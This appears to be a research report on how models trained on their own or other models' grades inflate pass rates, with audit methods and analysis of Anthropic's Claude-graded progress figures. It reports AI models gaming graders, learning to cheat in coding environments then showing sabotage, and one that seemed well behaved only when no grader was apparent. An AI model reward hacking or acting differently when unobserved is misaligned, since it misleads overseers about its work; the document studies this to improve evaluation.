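To measure the effect of each source, Tan and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, on 375,000 generated arithmetic problems. They started with correct rewards and added controlled amounts of each error. More noise slowed learning and eventually made it collapse. At the same noise level, rewarding wrong answers did more damage than failing to reward right ones. Coupling strengthened the updates in both directions, which helped when the majority was right and hurt when it was wrong.

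They then ran the ordinary majority vote and used the answer key to correct some of its errors. Without corrections, the final accuracy was 57.6%. It rose to 66.6% when they removed 10% of the rewards for wrong answers, to 75.4% when they removed 30%, and to 96.0% when they removed all of them. Giving right answers every reward they had missed raised it only to 74.8%.

This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference between the two kinds of error. A majority vote makes errors only when a wrong answer gets at least as many votes as the right one, so it rewards wrong answers at least as often as it fails to reward right ones. Removing all the false positives can therefore mean correcting many more rewards than removing all the false negatives. The experiment with constant noise is better evidence that rewarding a wrong answer is worse than failing to reward a right one. This suggests giving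 the false-positive rate more weight than the true-positive rate when choosing a grader for training.

Tan and colleagues' own method replaces the single model with a small group of copies. The copies start out identical but train on different problems, so their mistakes gradually diverge. They all answer each problem, and the reward depends on their combined votes. The method trains on fewer samples when the copies disagree, and merges the copies into one model at the end. The table compares this method with other sources of reward, using two copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B for competition maths and four copies of the smaller model for arithmetic.

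| Source of the reward | Competition maths: average accuracy | Competition maths: at least one of 8 attempts right | Arithmetic: average accuracy | Arithmetic: at least one of 16 attempts right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 25.7% | 54.8% | 41.5% | 89.2% |
| Model as grader | 13.4% | 22.5% | 48.3% | 70.6% |
| Majority vote | 33.0% | 47.1% | 57.4% | 60.2% |
| Panel of copies | 37.5% | 52.8% | 71.5% | 75.8% |
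| Answer key | 38.9% | 55.5% | 93.2% | 95.5% |

Using a model as the grader roughly halved accuracy on competition maths, the worst result on that task. The majority vote raised average accuracy on both tasks, but it lowered the chance that at least one of several attempts would be right. In arithmetic, that chance fell from 89% to 60%. Training on its own votes evidently taught the model to commit to one answer, and it lost many of the right answers that it used to find only occasionally. An evaluation that reports only average accuracy would not show this loss.

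The panel recovered much of what the vote had lost. Tan and colleagues say in their abstract that it comes within 3.6% of training with an answer key, but this is a relative figure for competition maths, where the absolute gap is 1.4 points. In arithmetic, the gap is 21.7 points. The arithmetic problems are arguably the fairer test, because the researchers generated them to keep models from having seen them before. But the model trained on arithmetic was much smaller, so the two gaps aren't directly comparable.

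As with any panel, errors that all the members share remain, and copies of one model inherit all of its firm misunderstandings.

### What else a model learns from a flawed grader

Learning to exploit a grader can also change how a model behaves on other tasks. In November 2025, Anthropic reported on a model that had learned to cheat in some of its coding environments after researchers gave it hints. According to the summary in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the model began to show other harmful behaviour at the same point in training, including sabotage and cooperation with malicious users, but telling it during training that the cheating was acceptable prevented this. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, August 2026) describes a larger Anthropic model trained in 80 environments that the researchers knew were exploitable. It became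 willing to take seriously harmful actions in simulations when these would satisfy a grader, but appeared well behaved in tests with no clear grader. In both cases the rewards came from the training environments, not from the model itself, so it is unclear whether a model that learns to exploit its own grades would change in the same way.

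## Auditing self-grades with answers the model never sees

Training on self-grades can fail while the grades look excellent, so a developer needs a check that the training can't influence. One option is a *hidden answer key*, which covers a sample of tasks and which neither the model nor its grader ever sees. After each round of training, the developer compares the *pass rate*, the share of answers that the grader accepts as right, with the accuracy according to the hidden key. The audit works as follows:

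1. Draw a random sample of the tasks that the grader will handle, and obtain reliable answers or tests for them.
2. Keep the sample out of training and the key out of every prompt. Don't use either to tune the grader or to choose between checkpoints.
3. After each round, have the model answer the sample and the grader mark the answers. Then mark the same answers with the key.
4. Record the pass rate, the accuracy, and the grader's true-positive and false-positive rates. Store the answers, so that the original version of the grader can mark them too.

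Step 2 matters because a grader looks better on the examples its developers used to tune it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a grader that agreed with human labels 80% of the time on the 15 software directories used for tuning, but only 51.9% of the time, with the same prompt, on the full suite of 54 repositories. A team that uses known answers to decide when to stop training therefore needs a second set for the audit.

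### Where the gap comes from

Suppose a share *a* of the answers is right, and the grader accepts a share *t* of the right answers and a share *f* of the wrong ones. The pass rate is then *p* = *at* + (1 − *a*)*f*. Subtracting *a* from both sides gives the gap between the pass rate and the accuracy:

*p* − *a* = (1 − *a*)*f* − *a*(1 − *t*).

The first term counts the wrong answers that the grader accepts, and the second counts the right answers that it rejects. The two can cancel out. If half the answers are right and the grader misjudges 30% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones, the gap is zero even though 30% of its verdicts are wrong. The audit therefore records both rates as well as the gap.

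The gap can't exceed 1 − *a*, because the pass rate can't exceed 100%. A grader can overstate an accuracy of 95% by at most 5 points, and an accuracy of 20% by up to 80 points.

Accuracy before training can be used to predict the largest possible gap between pass rate and accuracy afterwards only if accuracy doesn't fall. In one experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), training against an imperfect grader raised the pass rate from 69.5% to 99.4%, while accuracy fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. The final gap was 97 points, above the limit of about 70 predicted from the starting accuracy.

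### Higher grades with the same accuracy

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, ran this audit on small models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. In each round, a model wrote four answers to each of 128 school maths problems from GSM8K and graded them without an answer key. DPO training then moved it towards the answers it had accepted and away from those it had rejected. Zhou used the hidden key on the 1,319 test problems, which were not in the training data.

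For the model with 4 billion parameters, the grader's pass rate rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, averaged over three training runs, while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. The pass rate therefore overstated accuracy by 51 points before training and 74 points after. When Zhou continued for five rounds and tested on 128 problems, the pass rate stayed near 90% and accuracy was roughly flat.

The model that wrote the answers also graded them, so the pass rate could have risen because the grader became more lenient. To test this, Zhou had the original version of each model grade the wrong answers from before and after training. Its false-positive rate rose from 65% on the earlier answers to 89% on the later ones for the 4-billion-parameter model, from 44% to 93% for the 8-billion one, and from 60% to 89% for the 14-billion one. Because the grader was the same, the wrong answers had become more convincing.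 The newer false positives were shorter on average, with a tidy structure and faulty arithmetic.

Zhou also ran a control with the same data and training method, but with rewards based on the answer key. The gap changed by less than 1 point and accuracy rose by 3 points. With rewards based on the grader's verdicts, the pass rate rose by 14 points and accuracy stayed flat, so the wider gap came from the self-grades and not from DPO.

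The size of the gap depended heavily on how many answers were wrong to begin with.

| Model and task | Accuracy before training | Largest gap at that accuracy | Gap after training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, school maths, reasoning suppressed | 20.9% | 79.1 points | 73.5 points | 90.6% |
| Qwen3 8B, school maths, reasoning suppressed | 32.0% | 68.0 points | 62.0 points | 93.0% |
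| Qwen3 4B, school maths, full reasoning | 83.6% | 16.4 points | 8.6 points | 54.0% |
| Qwen3 4B, factual questions (TruthfulQA) | 89.3% | 10.7 points | −4.1 points | not reported |

Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by turning off the models' reasoning mode and requiring answers in a short, fixed format, so the 74-point gap is a poor guide to ordinary use. With full reasoning, the gap was under 9 points, but only because the models gave few wrong answers. The grader still accepted more than half of those. A team that later moves to harder tasks could find the same grader much less reliable.

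The gap can also be substantial when a model's reasoning isn't suppressed. With normal reasoning and before any training on self-grades, Qwen3 1.7B solved about 30% of recent LiveCodeBench problems and had a gap of 27.5 points.

Zhou repeated the training with Google's Gemma 3 12B. In three of five runs, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points with no significant change in accuracy, but in the other two it didn't rise. A single run without such a rise is therefore weak evidence that a training method is safe. All these results come from one author and from models with at most 14 billion parameters, so the size of the effect in the largest current models is unknown.

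### Picking the best of many answers

The same problem can arise without training if the model writes many answers and submits the one it grades highest. Zhou had Qwen3 1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 LiveCodeBench problems. With one program per problem, the gap between the grader's pass rate and the pass rate on hidden tests was 20 percentage points. When the grader chose the best of 16, the gap grew to 59 percentage points, while the share of chosen programs that passed the hidden tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

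Drawing more samples raises the chance that the grader will accept something, but not the chance that an accepted answer is right. Suppose the model solves a hard problem in 1% of attempts, and the grader accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Then only about 8% of the accepted answers are right, however many the model writes. On training data, *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) makes the related point that the more attempts a model needs before one passes an imperfect check, the more likely that pass is a false positive. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) shows that an imperfect grader does almost as well as one with no false positives when there are few samples, but with many samples its false positives limit how well it can do.

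The loss can be large even with a fairly accurate grader. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) sampled 32 answers to each of 512 school maths problems from a small model that was right 20.9% of the time.

| How the final answer was chosen | Share right |
|---|---|
| Perfect grader | 77.2% |
| Grader with 10% of its verdicts reversed | 53.1% |
| Most common answer, no grader | 45.5% |
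| Grader with 30% of its verdicts reversed | 28.7% |
| Grader with 50% of its verdicts reversed | 21.1% |

Reversing one verdict in ten removed more than 40% of the possible gain. With three in ten reversed, taking the most common answer would have worked better. The reversals were random, whereas a real grader tends to favour particular mistakes.

### Why a panel still accepts the wrong answers

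A panel of graders from different model families reduces self-preference, so it might also help here. Zhou had other models grade answers that the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gave before and after training. The table shows the share of wrong answers that each grader accepted in one training run.

| Grader | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (the model itself) | 65.1% | 90.6% |
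| Qwen3 14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Panel of Qwen3 4B, Llama and Gemma, all must accept | 43.8% | 55.2% |

Even under the strictest possible rule, the panel accepted 55% of the wrong answers after training in the best of three runs, and 65% on average. The model had trained only on its own grades, but models from other companies also accepted many of its new mistakes.

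A panel of graders can outvote a member that favours its own answers, but it will miss a mistake that looks right to every member. Training on grades makes such mistakes more common.

For example, suppose half of a model's wrong answers are clumsy and half are convincing. Each of three graders accepts 10% of the clumsy ones and 90% of the convincing ones, or 50% overall. If their errors were unrelated, all three would accept a wrong answer only 12.5% of the time. But they tend to accept the same wrong answers, so all three agree on accepting one 36.5% of the time. If training then makes every wrong answer convincing, that rate rises to 73%. A majority vote would accept 97% of wrong answers, more than the 90% a single grader would accept.

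Zhou proves more generally that no voting rule that counts acceptances in an answer's favour can avoid this problem if each grader is more likely to accept a wrong answer the more plausible it looks. In Zhou's data, however, shared errors explain only part of the panel's failure after training. The three members' false-positive rates multiply to 47%, so the panel would have accepted nearly half of the wrong answers even if its members' errors had been independent. The panel failed mainly because training had raised all three rates.

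Training on the panel's verdict left accuracy unchanged, but the panel's false-positive rate rose from 41% to 73%. The rate for a Qwen3 14B grader that wasn't used in training also rose, from 56% to 85%.

Other studies have measured how much independent information a panel provides. If the errors of *n* graders have an average correlation of *r*, the panel is equivalent to about *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent graders. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 among ten graders, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. The correlation was stronger among the most accurate graders, including those from different companies. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine graders were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, which would almost never have happened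 if their errors had been independent. Neither result depends on training against the panel.

### Committing to an answer first

Zhou's remedy is to have the grader work out its own answer before it judges the model's. When Zhou showed the grader the model's answer and told it to solve the problem itself and reject answers it was unsure of, it accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. That rate fell to 1.2% when the grader, still able to see the model's answer, had to write down its own before comparing the two and accept the model's only if they matched.

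This result comes from a test on 128 problems. On the full test set, Zhou hid the model's answer from the grader until the grader had solved the problem itself. The grader then accepted about 1% of the wrong answers and 97% of the right ones.

Having the grader commit to its own answer first works because it can then accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. Its false-positive rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate on those problems, which was 7%. When the grader could see the model's answer, its false-positive rate was 71.9%, so it evidently wasn't solving the problems independently.

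Zhou then used this kind of grading as the training reward. Across three runs, the grader accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but the model's accuracy barely changed.

The experiment's conditions favoured the remedy. The same model got 93% of the problems right when grading but only 20% when answering, because Zhou had suppressed its reasoning in the answers. In practice, a team would let such a model reason when answering, so the grader would have much less of an advantage. Zhou also limited the ordinary grader to 256 tokens, and some of its leniency may have arisen because it had too little room to check the answers.

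When the grader has no advantage, it may repeat the mistake. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six models that answer questions about medical images. The models accepted 71% of their own wrong answers on average. When they answered the same questions again without seeing their earlier answers, they gave the same wrong answer, or one compatible with it, 79% of the time.

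*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026), a small study, comes closest to independently replicating the remedy. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote Python programs in batches of eight, and the two best from each batch served as examples for the next. Half of a program's score came from tests and half from Claude Opus 4.8, which used a grading prompt from DeepEval, a popular evaluation package. Hidden tests measured whether the programs really worked.

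On one task, merging overlapping intervals, 90 of 96 programs in the first run and 93 of 96 in the second scored at least 0.8 but failed the hidden tests. Opus, the grader, quoted the faulty line as a reason for full marks. When it had to write its own solution before grading, the number of these programs fell to zero in both runs. On a second task, reading durations such as hours and minutes from text, the same step increased the number of wrong but highly rated programs from 37 to 50 in the first run and from 41 to 75 in the second, because Opus's own solution was wrong.

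Gozel recommends a low-compute check before using the remedy: the grader solves the tasks itself, and its solutions are scored with tests it hasn't seen. Opus solved the interval task in only one of three attempts. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved it in all three. When Haiku served as the ordinary grader, only 4 of 96 programs scored at least 0.8 but failed the hidden tests. A more capable model is therefore not always the better grader for a particular task. Opus's low success rate also suggests that the remedy could easily have failed on the interval task, since the grader commits to a single solution for the whole run.

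This study used only four tasks, two of them too easy to show any effect, and its author is founding a company that assesses automated graders. Its survey of popular evaluation software is still useful. None of the 24 relevant default configurations had the grader commit first, and nine used the kind of instruction that had failed in Zhou's test.

*Competence, Not Accuracy* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) works out how good the grader has to be. On a question with *k* possible answers, a grader that solves it correctly with probability *c* and accepts only answers that match its own has a true-positive rate of *c*. If its mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong answers, its false-positive rate is (1 − *c*)/(*k* − 1). The two rates are equal when *c* = 1/*k*, so a grader that only guesses provides no information.

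In tests by Chen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet solved 27% of research-level maths questions with five options, where guessing would give 20%. Its grades distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. When the researchers used those grades to decide which changes to a model's instructions to keep, the final score was 24%, compared with 35% when they decided at random. This suggests that a poor grader may do more harm than having none, though they ran each version only twice.

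Committing first also requires answers that a program can compare, such as numbers or code with tests, so it has no obvious equivalent for essays. The grader could perhaps commit to a list of criteria before reading the essay, but Zhou leaves this to future work.

### Correcting the pass rate

If a developer knows a grader's error rates, it can try to work backwards from the pass rate to the accuracy. Rearranging the formula for the pass rate gives

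*a* = (*p* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*).

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which comes from medical screening. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for model graders. The developer estimates *t* and *f* on a sample with known answers, then uses them to correct the grader's pass rate on a much larger set.

The correction works well on Zhou's data from before training. The pass rate was 0.716, the false-positive rate 0.651 and the true-positive rate 0.964, so the estimate is 0.065/0.313, or 0.21, which matches the true accuracy. But if the developer applies the same error rates after training, when the pass rate is 0.938, the estimate is 0.287/0.313, or 0.92, while the true accuracy was 0.20. The formula holds the grader's error rates constant, so the whole rise in the pass rate is counted as better answers.

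The developer has to remeasure both error rates after every round of training. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the share of right answers changes, as long as the grader's error rates on right and wrong answers stay the same. Training on the grader's verdicts breaks this condition because it changes which wrong answers the grader receives.

Correcting a grader's verdicts with error rates from another model or another set of questions can also fail. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions where Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The grader's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with one shared set of error rates put it 33 points behind, with a 95% range of 19 to 49. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) applied error rates from a full test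 set to easier parts of it, and 30 of 35 corrected accuracies were above 100%.

### How many hidden items are needed

Even with fresh error rates, the correction becomes unstable as *t* and *f* get closer, because the formula divides by their difference. That difference was only 0.059 after Zhou's training in the one run with published error rates. The pass rate in that run must have been about 0.918, the value at which the formula gives the correct accuracy of 0.20. Using the three-run average of 0.938 instead would give 0.54, so a 2-point difference in the pass rate changes the estimate by 34 points.

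Lee and colleagues give a formula for the uncertainty. If the hidden items are a random sample of *H* tasks and the set without answers is very large, the standard error is approximately

√([(1 − *a*)*f*(1 − *f*) + *at*(1 − *t*)] / *H*) / (*t* − *f*).

The table applies this to Zhou's error rates, at about 20% accuracy.

| Method | *f* | *t* | Standard error with 400 hidden items | Hidden items for a standard error of 2 points |
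|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected pass rate, before training | 0.651 | 0.964 | 7 points | about 4,800 |
| Corrected pass rate, after training | 0.906 | 0.965 | 23 points | about 54,000 |
| Corrected pass rate, grader solves first without seeing the answer | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.6 points | about 40 |
| Share of right answers among the hidden items, no grader | | | 2 points | 400 |

With the ordinary grader, the developer would do much better to ignore its verdicts and simply count the right answers among the hidden items. The correction is worth using only with an accurate grader. If half of the answers are right and the grader is equally good at recognising right and wrong ones, it has to judge more than about 85% of each correctly to beat a direct count. (The figure of 40 items is too optimistic in practice, since so small a sample can't reliably measure a false-positive rate of 1%.)

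Lee and colleagues tested seven graders on data from Chatbot Arena, and none was accurate enough to beat a direct count of the same number of human labels, although GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough to do so on AlpacaEval. In one of their examples, about 200 labelled items give a 95% range less than 10 points wide, but the estimated accuracy is zero, so the range can only extend upward. With the same grader and an accuracy of 50%, 200 items would give a range of about 18 points.

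Fiedler tested PPI++, a safer way to combine the two kinds of evidence. It starts with the accuracy on the hidden items and adjusts it according to how the grader's pass rate on those items differs from its pass rate on the full set. The adjustment shrinks towards zero as the grader gets worse, leaving only the accuracy on the hidden items. PPI++ was the most reliable method he tested, but it requires the model being measured to answer hidden items, and with the weakest graders its ranges still often missed the true difference.

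Detecting a gap takes far fewer items than correcting for it. With 100 hidden items, the standard error of the gap in Zhou's experiment would be about 5 points, so the developer would almost certainly detect a gap of 74 points. The increase of 23 points during training would also be easy to detect.

Auditing a highly accurate model requires a larger sample, because the model makes few mistakes on which to test the grader. At 95% accuracy, 400 hidden items contain only about 20 wrong answers. If the grader accepts half of them, the standard error of its false-positive rate is 11 points. The developer can add harder problems to collect more wrong answers, but should report the results on those problems separately, since the grader may make different errors on them.

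## Reading progress figures that a developer's own model has graded

A developer can check its grader against hidden answers, but people outside the company usually can't. They see a figure rise from one version to the next and have to work out from the description whether the models improved or the grading changed. Anthropic published three such figures in 2026. All three measure how well Claude does the company's own work, and Claude models did the grading.

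### What Anthropic measured

Two of the figures come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026. One is the success rate of sessions with Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs code for Anthropic's staff. A session counts as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, the rate reached 76% in May 2026, a rise of 50 percentage points in six months from about 26%.

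The other is about research judgement. Anthropic looked at sessions in which a researcher investigated an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing, and picked 129 moments when the researcher took a detour. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude then judged whether the model's next step or the human's was better. Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview, its best in April 2026, won 64%.

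The third figure is the R&D Automation Index, which Anthropic introduced in September 2026. It rates the company's research and development tasks on a scale by Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. According to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, Claude "leads" a task if it can do most of it from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. That was true of 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February. The table's details about the index come from *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

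| Figure | Sample | Grader | What the grader saw | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding sessions | Staff sessions at four levels of difficulty, number not given | A Claude model, version not given | Not stated, presumably the session record | None reported |
| Next research step | 129 chosen moments from January to March 2026 | A separate Claude, version not given | Both suggestions and how the session turned out | None reported, but a second set of 127 moments tested for bias |
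| R&D Automation Index | About 15,000 tasks from July 2026 work records, grouped into 542 categories at several levels | A separate Claude model | Another Claude's research into how staff did the tasks | None mentioned in press accounts; Anthropic proposes third-party validation |

Anthropic gives caveats for all three figures. Changes in workload can affect the coding rate in the short term. The company chose the 129 moments because the human's decision had room for improvement, so the 64% doesn't mean that Claude has better research judgement than the staff. Anthropic calls the index a prototype, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the lack of standard methods and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work.

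### What public benchmarks leave out

These figures are still worth having, because public benchmarks don't measure how much of a company's real work a model can do. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) argues that scores on capability benchmarks may not reflect real automation, or show whether people can still oversee research as it speeds up. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, also finds the existing evidence insufficient and says that it comes almost entirely from "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies.

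Anthropic gives an example of work that would be hard to turn into a public benchmark because it involved a live failure on the company's own cluster. A routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude some text and access to the cluster. In about two hours, Claude found the obscure debugging setting responsible and confirmed a fix. Anthropic says this work would normally take two to three days.

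That session was also easy to grade, because success meant that the crashes stopped. A session in which a researcher asks why a model scored poorly on a benchmark is harder to grade, because Claude may give a plausible explanation that nobody tests. A Claude grader is probably much more reliable on the first kind of session, but the published success rate doesn't separate the two.

### Constant bias and growing bias

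A biased grader doesn't necessarily ruin a trend. Suppose a developer publishes success rates for four versions of a model, and the grader always accepts 95% of the real successes. In case A, the models improve, and the grader also accepts 25% of the failures of every version. In case B, the models don't improve, but the grader accepts a larger share of the failures with each new version.

| Version | A: true success | A: failures accepted | A: published rate | B: true success | B: failures accepted | B: published rate |
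|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 25% | 46% | 30% | 25% | 46% |
| 2 | 40% | 25% | 53% | 30% | 35% | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 25% | 60% | 30% | 45% | 60% |
| 4 | 60% | 25% | 67% | 30% | 55% | 67% |

The published rates are identical in the two cases. In case A they are too high, but the direction is right. The published rise is 21 points, while the true rise is 30, because a better model has fewer failures for the grader to accept by mistake. In case B the whole trend comes from the grading.

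The leniency in case B could grow for several reasons. The developer might replace the grader with a more lenient version, which the developer can prevent by freezing the grader. The models' mistakes might become more convincing, as they did in Zhou's experiments even with a frozen grader. Or the newer models might resemble the grader more closely than the old ones did, and so benefit more from a bias towards related models.

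People could tell the two cases apart by grading a fairly small sample, such as 50 random sessions from the first version and 50 from the last. Each estimated success rate would have a standard error of about 7 points. They would find a rise of about 30 points in case A and roughly none in case B. An agreement rate between the grader and people, pooled across versions, would be much less useful because it could hide the change.

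### Could bias explain the rise in coding success?

Some of the 50-point rise could come from the grader, but probably not all of it. If the true success rate had stayed the same, the share of failed sessions that the grader accepts would have had to rise by at least 50 points, slightly more than the largest rise Zhou saw, which was in a model trained directly on its own grades. If Anthropic uses the same kind of grader to train Claude, outsiders have more reason to worry that the grader inflated the rise.

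The mix of tasks could also have changed, since staff don't give the same work to a new model as to an old one. Suppose the open-ended category contains two kinds of task, and Claude's success rate stays at 80% on one and 20% on the other. If the easier kind went from 10% of sessions to 93%, the overall rate would rise from 26% to 76% with no improvement in Claude. A shift that large seems unlikely, but a smaller one could account for part of the rise. If staff instead gave better models harder problems, the published trend would understate the improvement.

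The success rate also depends partly on how closely users are watching, because a session with a hidden mistake can count as a success if nobody corrects it. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck because Claude produces so much code, and engineers who are short of time may correct fewer mistakes. The success rate would then rise even if the code were no better.

Anthropic also tested Claude as a reviewer of the company's code, using known bugs. It estimates that an automated Claude review of every change would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its public site. That would be useful in a reviewer, but Claude would still have missed about two thirds. These bugs had already escaped human engineers, so they were probably harder to spot than most. Still, a grader that misses such bugs would count some faulty sessions as successes.

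### Hindsight and the better next step

The next-step comparison is better designed to measure a trend. Anthropic tested all the models on the same 129 moments, which kept the mix of tasks constant and made it possible to use one grader for every model. Anthropic doesn't say which Claude did the grading or whether it used the same one throughout.

The 64% figure is harder to interpret. The grader could see that the human's step had led to a detour, but had to imagine the result of the model's suggestion because nobody had tried it. This favors the model's suggestion over a step known to have gone wrong. The advantage should be similar for every model, so the rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than the 64% itself.

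The rise is still fairly small, at about 17 of the 129 comparisons, or roughly twice the standard error if the two results are treated as independent samples. A slight grading bias towards the newest model's way of writing or reasoning could produce much of it, but a bias towards Claude in general would raise both figures and leave most of the trend intact.

Anthropic checked the grader for bias on 127 other moments, where the human's next move was already strong. The grader preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. This rules out a grader that nearly always picks Claude, but it could still have a moderate preference, since nobody knows how often an unbiased grader would have preferred the models' suggestions. Anthropic also reports one figure for all the models, so the check can't show whether the grader favoured newer models more than older ones.

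The two sets give a rough idea of how Claude compares with the researchers overall. If every moment were like one set or the other, and Mythos Preview won 64% of the first kind and 20% of the second, about 68% of moments would have to be of the first kind for it to beat the human half the time. Anthropic doesn't estimate how common such detours are.

Researchers could easily repeat this test with another company's model as the grader. The published chart covers nine Claude models, so one pass would take 1,161 comparisons, or 2,322 if the grader saw each pair in both orders. If the newer models kept their lead, a bias towards related Claude models would be a much less likely explanation for it. Researchers could also judge a sample themselves without knowing which suggestion was Claude's.

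### Why the automation index can jump

The index counts tasks graded above a threshold, so a small change in how the grader interprets the definition can move many tasks across it. The index classes 26% of the work as led by Claude and at least another 64% as one level lower, where Claude does large chunks under close human direction. The difference between leading a task and doing large chunks of it is a matter of judgement. If the grader wrongly promoted one in six of the tasks that belong on the lower level, half of the 26% would be misgraded.

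However, a constant error of this kind probably can't explain the rise. If 30% of the work had been on the lower level in February, promoting one in six of those tasks would have put Claude in the lead on 5% of the work, but the index showed less than 1%. Either very little work was on the lower level then, or the grader was stricter about the February evidence.

The evidence may have changed between months. Anthropic took the tasks from work records, messages on Slack (a workplace chat service) and other documents from July 2026. If it rated earlier months against the same list, it kept the mix of tasks constant but may have left out work that staff did in February and had stopped doing by July. Older records may also contain less detail about how people used Claude, especially if staff only later began to write down what they delegated. An outside reviewer could test this by interviewing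 the people who did a sample of the tasks in both months.

### Figures that don't depend on a Claude grader

If Claude is really getting better at this work, results that don't rely on its judgement should improve too, and some do. Anthropic gives each new model the code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Opus 4 achieved an average speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about 52 times in April 2026. Anthropic says a skilled human would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times. It warns that the speedup depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so the comparison between models is more meaningful than the size of any one speedup.

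The speed test confirms that Claude has become better at reaching a fixed goal, but it can't show whether Claude is better at choosing goals, where Anthropic says large gaps remain. Another outside measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It estimates the length of tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. In Anthropic's summary of METR's results, this length rose from about an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 a year later. For Mythos Preview, METR could say only that it was at least 16 hours, because the model was near the upper limit of the test. METR's measure is therefore least informative about the newest models, for which Anthropic reports its best results.

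*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) is closer to a test of research judgement. The researchers gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions. The original papers' human authors graded the results and rejected both of the papers the agents wrote.

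Two papers are a very small sample, and authors may judge an approach harshly when it differs from their own. But these authors had worked on the same question for months and knew where a plausible answer was likely to be wrong. A Claude grader reading a session record may not know that. The result is also compatible with Anthropic's 76%, because an open-ended coding session can be a few hours of debugging with an engineer on hand, while these agents had to carry out a whole project over days.

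Anthropic has reported a much better result for agents doing research on their own. Its agents studied how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, and recovered 97% of the performance gap between the weak supervisor and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had recovered 23% in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, so the agents had a score to improve, which the agents in the other study did not. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

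### What METR found in Anthropic's evidence

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued, based partly on a staff survey, that there was very little risk that Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research. In a May review, METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one.

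METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the report. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that none of this applies to Mythos Preview. The survey data came from people, so human involvement doesn't make a developer's figures reliable.

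In this case the developer's argument depended on its model not being very capable. A risk report can give a company a reason to understate progress, although readers tend to expect exaggeration and may be right to expect it in an announcement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the next report, from August. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also found that the public report "overall understates" how much development had sped up.

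The public and private versions of that report differed in tone. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that the public version described research as significantly faster with AI, but not yet twice as fast. The private version gave a central estimate of just under 2 times and added that a higher value was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

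### An outside estimate of the pace

METR worked inside Anthropic for 11 weeks and published its own estimate in November. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied on internal data and staff interviews. Its main measurement was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved on this index 1.9 times as fast as before (95% range 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

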